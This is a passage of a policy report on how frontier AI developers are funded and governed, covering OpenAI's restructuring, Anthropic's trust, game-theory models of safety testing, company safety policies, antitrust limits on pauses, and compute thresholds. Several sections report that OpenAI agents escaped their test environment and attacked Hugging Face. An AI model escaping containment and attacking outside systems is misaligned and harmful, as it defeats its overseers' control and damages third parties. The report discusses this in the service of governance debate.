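| Ai2's Olmo 2 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1/87 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1/16 |

The Swiss universities would have had to use 16 times as much computing to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. Better methods and data can make up for some of the gap in compute, but Ai2 and the Swiss universities are not really trying to match the best commercial models. They publish their training data and code as well as their weights so that other researchers can study how a model was made, and they mostly compare their models with others that are equally open.

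### Why training needs investors

A developer has to pay for chips, data and researchers long before it has a model to sell. Anthropic's operating loss in 2024, for example, was more than seven times its revenue. Its funders had to cover that loss without knowing whether the company would ever make a profit.

Donors could fund AI developers in principle, but they would get no money back, and few people can give away billions of dollars every year. Banks want regular repayments and collateral, and a young developer can offer little of either. Shareholders accept the risk because their shares could become worth many times what they paid. A nonprofit can charge for its services and keep a surplus, but it can't sell shares in itself, because it has no owners and may not distribute profits.

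High risk also makes investors dislike limits on their returns. Suppose someone invests $1 billion in a developer with a 10 percent chance of success, and the investment becomes worthless if the developer fails. The investor breaks even on average only if success multiplies the investment by ten. If a rule capped the return at five times the investment, the average payout would be at most $500 million, half the investment, no matter how valuable the company became.

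Shares also help companies pay staff. A start-up that cannot match Google's salaries can offer researchers part of its future value, which a nonprofit without shares cannot do. Owning shares gives employees a reason to want the company to grow and to resist decisions that would make their shares worth less.

This explanation fits start-ups such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral better than the older companies. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba were profitable long before they trained frontier models, and could pay for the work with revenue from advertising, software, cloud services or online shopping. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, which paid for its early research. These companies were for-profit for other reasons, and were among the few organisations that already had enough money to build AI.

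### How OpenAI became a for-profit company

OpenAI first tried to fund itself through donations. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges when it launched in 2015, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations. In 2025, OpenAI spent that much, on average, in less than a day and a half.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by its nonprofit. The subsidiary could sell stakes to investors and staff, but it capped what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could pay up to $1 billion. Any value beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

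As OpenAI's costs grew, its investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, reportedly approved $22.5 billion of funding on condition that OpenAI complete its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). In a May 2025 letter to California's Attorney General, OpenAI's lawyers defended the plan and maintained that the company was complying with its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2025). *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, written by the journalist who obtained the letter, argues that the company seemed to fear delays to its fundraising most. SoftBank's condition is more direct evidence that the need for capital drove the change, because the funding depended on the restructuring.

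OpenAI completed the change, a recapitalisation that replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of ownership at that date:

| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit | 26% |
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

The OpenAI Foundation held a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that lets it acquire more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but lost its exclusive right to supply cloud services.

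The exchange probably made the Foundation richer if OpenAI does moderately well, but poorer if it does extraordinarily well. Under the old terms, the nonprofit was paid last but kept all returns above the caps. Now it receives about a quarter of every gain from the first dollar, and the warrant only partly replaces the returns it gave up above the caps.

### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the conversion, the plan would have left a typical public benefit corporation and a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. OpenAI dropped the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

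Besides the mission-only rule for directors' safety decisions and the safety committee's power to halt a release, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains several other conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them. The company needs its written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry votes for directors.
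- A contract gives the Foundation's safety committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter.
- The Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The Attorney General can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.
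- A state court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Under these terms, the Foundation's board can still give up its special shares, and with them its control. The Attorney General would get three weeks' notice but has no veto under the agreement, although he kept his ordinary powers over charities and could go to court.

The two boards also have mostly the same members. When the recapitalisation closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. A second director had to leave the company's board within a year, but that would still leave six of the eight people with the power to remove the company's directors serving as company directors themselves. Weissman,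 a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

### *Musk v. OpenAI* and the stock market

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, tried to undo the conversion in court. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a charity and enriching themselves. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

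After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had filed in 2024, and the time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He claimed that he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023, but the jurors agreed with OpenAI that he should have known earlier. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed his claims.

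The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken any promise to run it as a charity. Musk said in May 2026 that he would appeal. He owned xAI by then, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Private lawsuits are an awkward way to protect a charity's purpose because the person with the money and motive to sue may also be a business rival, as in this case.

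In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a possible sale of shares to the public (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They may spend money on safety, but should be able to connect the spending to shareholders' long-term interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance three things. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists these as the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

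Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. A board could therefore delay a model for a year because of a safety concern, or release it after considering the same concern, and probably satisfy the law. OpenAI's directors have less freedom in such decisions because their company's charter requires them to consider only its mission on safety questions.

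Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would be about $17 billion of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation AP gives. In a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Listing therefore lets many more people sue, but all of them are investors, who usually lose money when a company delays a product. Users, employees without shares and people harmed by a model cannot sue to enforce the duty.

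A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a simple majority of votes to do this, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to approve any change to the stated mission, and the California Attorney General would have to be notified.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to make its public purpose harder to ignore by giving outsiders power over its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single Class T share, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, and later three,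 as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones.

Anthropic's trust now elects four of the company's seven directors, The Tech Portal reports, but it cannot fill one of those seats on its own. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees choose three directors themselves. Shareholders choose another three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. A Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on this committee. If the other six directors split evenly over whether to release a risky model, the seventh, whom the founders had probably accepted, would cast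 the deciding vote.

The trustees also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They would have to replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to dismiss him.

The founders' power comes from another special share, which gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The seven founders own roughly equal stakes and would have had limited say after the listing without this share, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Business partners mostly hold shares without a vote. Anthropic had to be a for-profit company to get investors' money, but this share structure meant it could raise $81.3 billion from the public without letting the new shareholders outvote the founders or the trust.

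It is less clear who controls the trustees. They choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). In early October, loops noted that the trust agreement was not public and guessed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. After Anthropic published its prospectus later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On his reading, the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, so nobody could replace most of the board in one annual vote.

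### Does legal form change what a company does?

People who think a developer's legal form matters can point to OpenAI's restructuring. Because OpenAI was a nonprofit, the attorneys general could demand changes, and the company kept a safety committee and a controlling Foundation that its first plan would have removed from the business. Legal form can also protect directors who want to be careful. Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, and anyone who bought shares after that warning will find it hard to complain. On Anthropic's first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

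The sceptics' best evidence comes from OpenAI, where the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). The directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not stop the staff from leaving for a richer company.

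This episode is weaker evidence about safety than about power, because people still dispute why the board acted. Fortune mentions reports that safety was part of the reason, while at Musk's trial two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, spoke of concerns about Altman's truthfulness. So the episode does not show whether employees would have revolted against, for example, a decision to delay one dangerous model.

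Anthropic's structure has not yet faced a comparable conflict in public. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Head Topics that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow the pace of development only if the whole industry does. This is compatible with Amodei's promise, since a company can hold back one unsafe system without slowing down in general. But it suggests that competition limits what even a company with unusual governance will do alone, which is one reason many people want common standards.

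Some critics worry instead that a board with a mission may have too much freedom. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. A dispute over that board's decisions led several American states to sell almost $1 billion of pension fund investments. Fried, a critic interviewed by Fortune, objected that the directors could do as they liked, however much they damaged Unilever, and were hard to remove. A safety board with the same independence could stop a dangerous model, but it could also make an expensive mistake without being accountable to anyone.

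It is hard to tell from comparing companies whether legal form affects their conduct. Anthropic's founders cared about AI risks before they made it a benefit corporation, so if it behaves more cautiously than Meta, the reason may be its founders rather than its legal form. A company that changes its form under the same owner would be a better test. Musk founded xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, and it had given up that status by May 2024. Outsiders noticed no change in its conduct at the time, and the press did not report the change of status until 2025. This is only modest evidence that legal form has little effect, because xAI had been a benefit corporation for little more than a year and had no independent trust or foundation to hold it to its purpose.

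## Why set standards for every developer instead of relying on each company's own governance?

A charter or safety policy can make one company's directors more cautious, but they still have to compete with developers that have made no such promise. Nearly all frontier developers need sales and investment, so they feel pressure to release models quickly. If one holds back a model for more testing, some customers will buy a rival's instead. The careful company loses revenue, and the public ends up using models from less careful ones. The argument for common standards is therefore that binding one company achieves little unless its rivals have to follow the same rules.

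### Two firms and a safety test

Suppose two firms each earn 10 from selling a model. Each can run a safety test that costs 2. If only one firm tests, its model comes out later and it loses 4 in sales to the other. Each firm that skips the test also lowers both firms' expected earnings by 1.5 each, for example because an accident would make the public distrust AI in general.

| | If the other firm tests | If the other firm skips |
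|---|---|---|
| A firm that tests earns | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 − 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |
| A firm that skips earns | 10 + 4 − 1.5 = 12.5 | 10 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 7 |

Whatever the other firm does, each firm earns 4.5 more by skipping the test. It saves the test's cost of 2, earns 4 more in sales and bears only 1.5 in additional harm. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms skip the test and earn 7, although each would earn 8 if both tested.

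A binding rule leads both firms to test if the expected penalty for skipping the test is more than 4.5. If the regulator catches only half of the firms that skip, the penalty has to be more than 9. When both firms test, each earns 1 more than it would without the rule. A firm can therefore sincerely support a law that requires testing and still skip the test until the law passes.

If only one firm had to test, perhaps because of its charter, it would earn 2.5 and its rival 12.5. The expected harm to each firm would fall from 3 to 1.5. But this assumes that an untested model does the same harm however many people use it. If harm rises in proportion to sales, and the rival's sales rise from 10 to 14, the expected harm to each firm would be 2.1. If the firm that tests lost all its customers to the rival, the harm would return to 3.

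The result can change if there is a third firm that also earns 10 and is exempt from the rule. With no rule, all three firms would skip the test and earn 5.5 each. If the two covered firms each lose 4 in sales to the exempt firm, they earn 2.5 each, which is less than they would earn with no rule, and the exempt firm earns 16.5. The rule costs each covered firm 2 for the test and saves it 3 in harm, so the covered firms still gain if each loses less than 1 in sales. Exempting a firm too small to attract many of their customers may therefore do little damage, but exempting a full-sized competitor can defeat the rule's purpose.

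American legislators cannot directly bind Chinese developers, so those developers are in the position of the third firm. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a new regulator would make models wait for approval and handicap the United States against China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Dario Amodei answers that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the government has other ways to slow China down, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi.

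### Company safety policies and their revisions

Anthropic's policy is a good test of the argument, because the company has explained in writing why it changed the policy. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, regardless of what other developers did.

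Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026 in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations can be much more demanding. For models that could help expert teams make novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to warn policymakers about specific threats and to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses. It recommends that the industry show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the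 model's weights.

Anthropic also made commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments mainly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as those that could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
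| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when several developers are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, which is when a firm in the example loses most by testing alone.

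Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. However, the company admits in the policy that it had not yet faced a situation where it would have to pause while others continued. The revision is therefore evidence of how Anthropic expected competition to affect it, and a sceptic could say that competition was a convenient excuse.

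Other developers had already made their safety policies depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Such clauses can be reasonable for each company, but if every company has one, a single careless developer can lead the rest to weaken their safeguards.

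According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Developers have sometimes held back without waiting for their rivals, which is evidence against the simplest form of the argument. In a late November 2026 post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. That is a long delay in a market where the capability lead had recently changed hands about every seven weeks. OpenAI also paused some of its training after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. These decisions show that a company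 can bear a delay of several weeks, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a delay of a year.

### Pledges to match rivals

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in which he asked developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He cited AI's growing role in developing AI and the Hugging Face attack. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds of them took part in the attack.

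Amodei proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that frontier companies coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments cooperate internationally. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession for a company than slowing down. Musk replied only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan.

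Embedded evaluators are outside experts with access similar to an employee's, including to a developer's internal systems, training processes and risk assessments. They could make conditional promises more credible. Suppose the two firms in the example face the same choice every year and agree to test, but each will stop testing if the other cheats. A firm that cheats gains 4.5 in the first year and then loses 1 in every later year, so after five more years it is worse off than if it had kept its word. The agreement can therefore last if both firms are patient and each can see, with the evaluators' help, what the other is doing. It is much more fragile if either firm thinks a single year's lead could decide the contest, as some developers believe about AI that improves itself.

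In practice, evaluators have received less access than Amodei described. Mowshowitz credits the companies with letting evaluators in but finds that the evaluators have not had full employee-like access, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators' independence is also a concern. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Such a large contract gives an evaluator a reason to avoid offending its client. The same article objects that METR, a nonprofit evaluator that Amodei favours, gets part of its funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

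*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards for this problem. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The paper also defines four levels of assurance. Audits currently reach only the lowest level, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, a developer that relied on an audit of a rival would still be taking some of the rival's claims on trust.

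Amodei did not think pledges were enough. He wrote in September that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow development because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In a second essay in late November, he set out five principles for such a law and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". One principle is a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. Anthropic already applies a version of this limit internally, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

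### Antitrust limits on agreements among developers

Developers could try to escape the dilemma by signing a contract with each other, but antitrust law may forbid it. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification.

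Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category because competitors would be promising each other not to develop and release products. The researchers Alaga and Schuett have proposed a narrower scheme. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the developers commit themselves.

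| Form of the scheme | Antitrust risk according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The developers sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |

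A pause among developers would be more likely to hold if they had to notify their rivals, submit to compliance checks and face penalties for cheating. But these terms would also help a plaintiff prove that the competitors had an agreement.

A concern for safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought the product. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses. A proposed class action already accuses four developers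 of working together to slow AI. Holland & Knight find that existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly protect such agreements.

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop work when their models passed a certain danger threshold, companies that stopped would be complying with the law rather than conspiring. A statute would also let public officials choose the restrictions. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because competitors who meet to agree on a safety test could use the same meeting to agree on prices.

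Some critics suspect that a law could serve the same purpose as a cartel. The American Conservative argues that regulation would burden newcomers and so benefit Anthropic. Anthropic's support for regulation does not prove or disprove this. The two firms in the example would have an honest commercial reason to support a rule that makes everyone safer, since each gains 1 from it, but they might also support a useless rule if it kept out a third firm.

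### The White House Accord

In September 2026, the American government tried to bring the main developers together without a statute. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes what each company agreed to have:

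- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and corrects any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method. They promised to meet to develop standards and accepted that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

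Five of the ten leading developers in this report's earlier table signed, but Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The sixth signatory, Nvidia, is mainly a chip company. There is also no penalty for breaking the promises. In the example, a firm that promises to test still earns 4.5 more by skipping the tests, unless the resulting loss of trust would reduce its earnings by at least that much.

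The Accord did lead to further action. On 4 October, Trump announced a government group called the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its members met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have held their board committee meetings. The dates make it easier to notice when a company falls behind, but each company still chooses its own auditor.

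Pressure for a binding federal law grew at the same time. Twenty organisations wrote to the Senate on 16 September, asking it to give the government, not the companies, the power to set mandatory safety standards (ARI, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but legislators have not agreed on what a law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

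The content of a law matters as much as the number of companies it covers. California's SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer decides how demanding the framework is. ARI complains that no existing law requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a company can promise less in its legally binding document than in its voluntary one. If the two firms in the example had to publish a testing policy but could choose its contents, each would have a reason to promise very little. The rule would have to set a minimum test to change their decision.

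### What company governance does better

Setting a minimum is difficult when experts still disagree about how to measure the risks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that premature regulation could be badly designed, while waiting for mature research could take decades. He recommends that companies publish early, imperfect safety policies, find out what fails and revise them, much as they do with their products. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, which takes this approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was revised on 8 July 2026 for the fourth time in less than five months, and few legislatures could amend a statute that often.

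Anthropic's testing schedule shows why it is useful for a company to be able to correct its own rules. The company originally planned full evaluations after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led its teams to value frequent tests over thorough ones. If a law had imposed the three-month schedule on everyone, every developer would have had the same problem until the legislature changed the law. But the same freedom also allowed Anthropic to remove its promise to pause.

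A company can also fit its policies to its own products and staff, and other developers can copy what works. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants praise whichever practices they think Anthropic wants praised.

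If careful practices attract enough customers or staff, the dilemma disappears. Suppose a firm that tests alone gains sales from its rival instead of losing 4. The test costs 2 and prevents 1.5 in harm to the firm itself, so an advantage of just over 0.5 would be enough to make both firms test without any law. Such an advantage may be realistic for practices that are cheap or popular. For instance, Altman matched Amodei's pledge on evaluators the same day. It has been harder to get developers to adopt a long pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

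Officials can also impose and enforce conditions on a named company, as two attorneys general did during OpenAI's restructuring. This can be much faster than passing legislation. In June 2026, according to ARI, federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 for a time.

An official who can stop one company's model can also punish a company for political reasons. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that wide executive discretion will probably lead to arbitrary decisions. The libertarian think tank prefers a clear trigger for government action, such as the one in Anthropic's draft bill: a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A general rule with a trigger like this protects all companies equally from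 favouritism.

### Can a common standard freeze weak practice?

A common rule can also lock in a poor safety practice. If a law requires one specific test, developers will keep paying for it after researchers invent something better. Suppose the better test costs 1 more. As in the original dilemma, a firm that adopted it would bear the extra cost and delay alone, so both firms may wait until the government updates the rule. The standard was meant as a minimum, but it would then be the most that anyone does. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could similarly turn into a checkbox exercise or fall behind changes in the industry.

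One remedy is for the law to specify the result and leave the method open. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid, so it recommends requiring developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. But somebody has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and a company can dispute that decision more easily than a finding that it didn't run a required test. Brundage and colleagues would give part of this work to a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work.

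### Private governance

Ball, who co-wrote the earlier paper on entity-based regulation, doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Each body would have its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and developers could choose whether to join. Certified developers would receive protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits for injury or loss) over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants the bodies to compete so that people can learn which approach works best.

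The plan uses a reward where an ordinary statute would use a penalty. In the example, the protection would have to be worth more than 4.5 to persuade a firm to test. Its value would depend on how often courts would otherwise hold developers responsible for their customers' actions. Ball thinks this risk could be very large, because liability often depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and people can misuse a general form of intelligence in almost any way. He compares developers with telephone companies, which do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. But if developers expected to lose few such cases, they would have little reason to join, and the least careful might stay out.

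The protection would not cover everything. Ball writes that OpenAI probably should be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people. The attack on Hugging Face a year later resembled this case more than misuse by a customer, so certification would probably not have protected OpenAI from claims over the attack.

A private body that required expensive tests might also lose clients to a more lenient one, just as a firm that tests when its rivals don't loses sales. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but ARI thinks that only the government should have final authority over the standards. ARI would let officials check developers at first and gradually hand the work to approved private firms as a market for them develops. ARI and Amodei also both oppose protecting developers from lawsuits in return for compliance, and Ball's plan depends on that incentive.

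Even without that incentive, an intermediary could help developers exchange information. Sharing research on safeguards might save them time and computing power, but Ball notes that direct exchanges between competitors could violate antitrust law. A government agency or private body could instead collect the findings and pass them on.

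## Should a law be triggered by the model, its use or the size of the company?

A legislature that wants to regulate the developers of dangerous AI needs a way to identify them. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that the test should be based on the company, because models change too quickly and people use them in too many ways. They mainly opposed two bills. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have applied to organisations whose AI systems affected people's access to jobs, loans or medical care.

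### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler based their case for compute on scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as its training compute rises. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, which means they can do more harm if misused and more people come to depend on them. Training compute therefore gives a rough forecast of a model's abilities before the model exists.

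Developers plan expensive training runs in advance, so they can forecast whether a model will exceed a compute threshold early enough for the forecast to be useful. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will exceed a threshold.

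Developers that use less compute to stay below a law's threshold usually have to accept a weaker model, which is the kind lawmakers were less worried about anyway.

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute either from the chips and their running time or from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. In the comparisons that Erben and colleagues examined, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A model could therefore have 0.85 × 10^26 operations by one method and 1.19 × 10^26 by the other. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean, which here is just above 10^26. But such checks are still mostly theoretical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the American and European rules relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

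In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) agree with Heim and Koessler that compute should serve as a first filter. After the veto of SB 1047, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended compute thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

### Reasoning models

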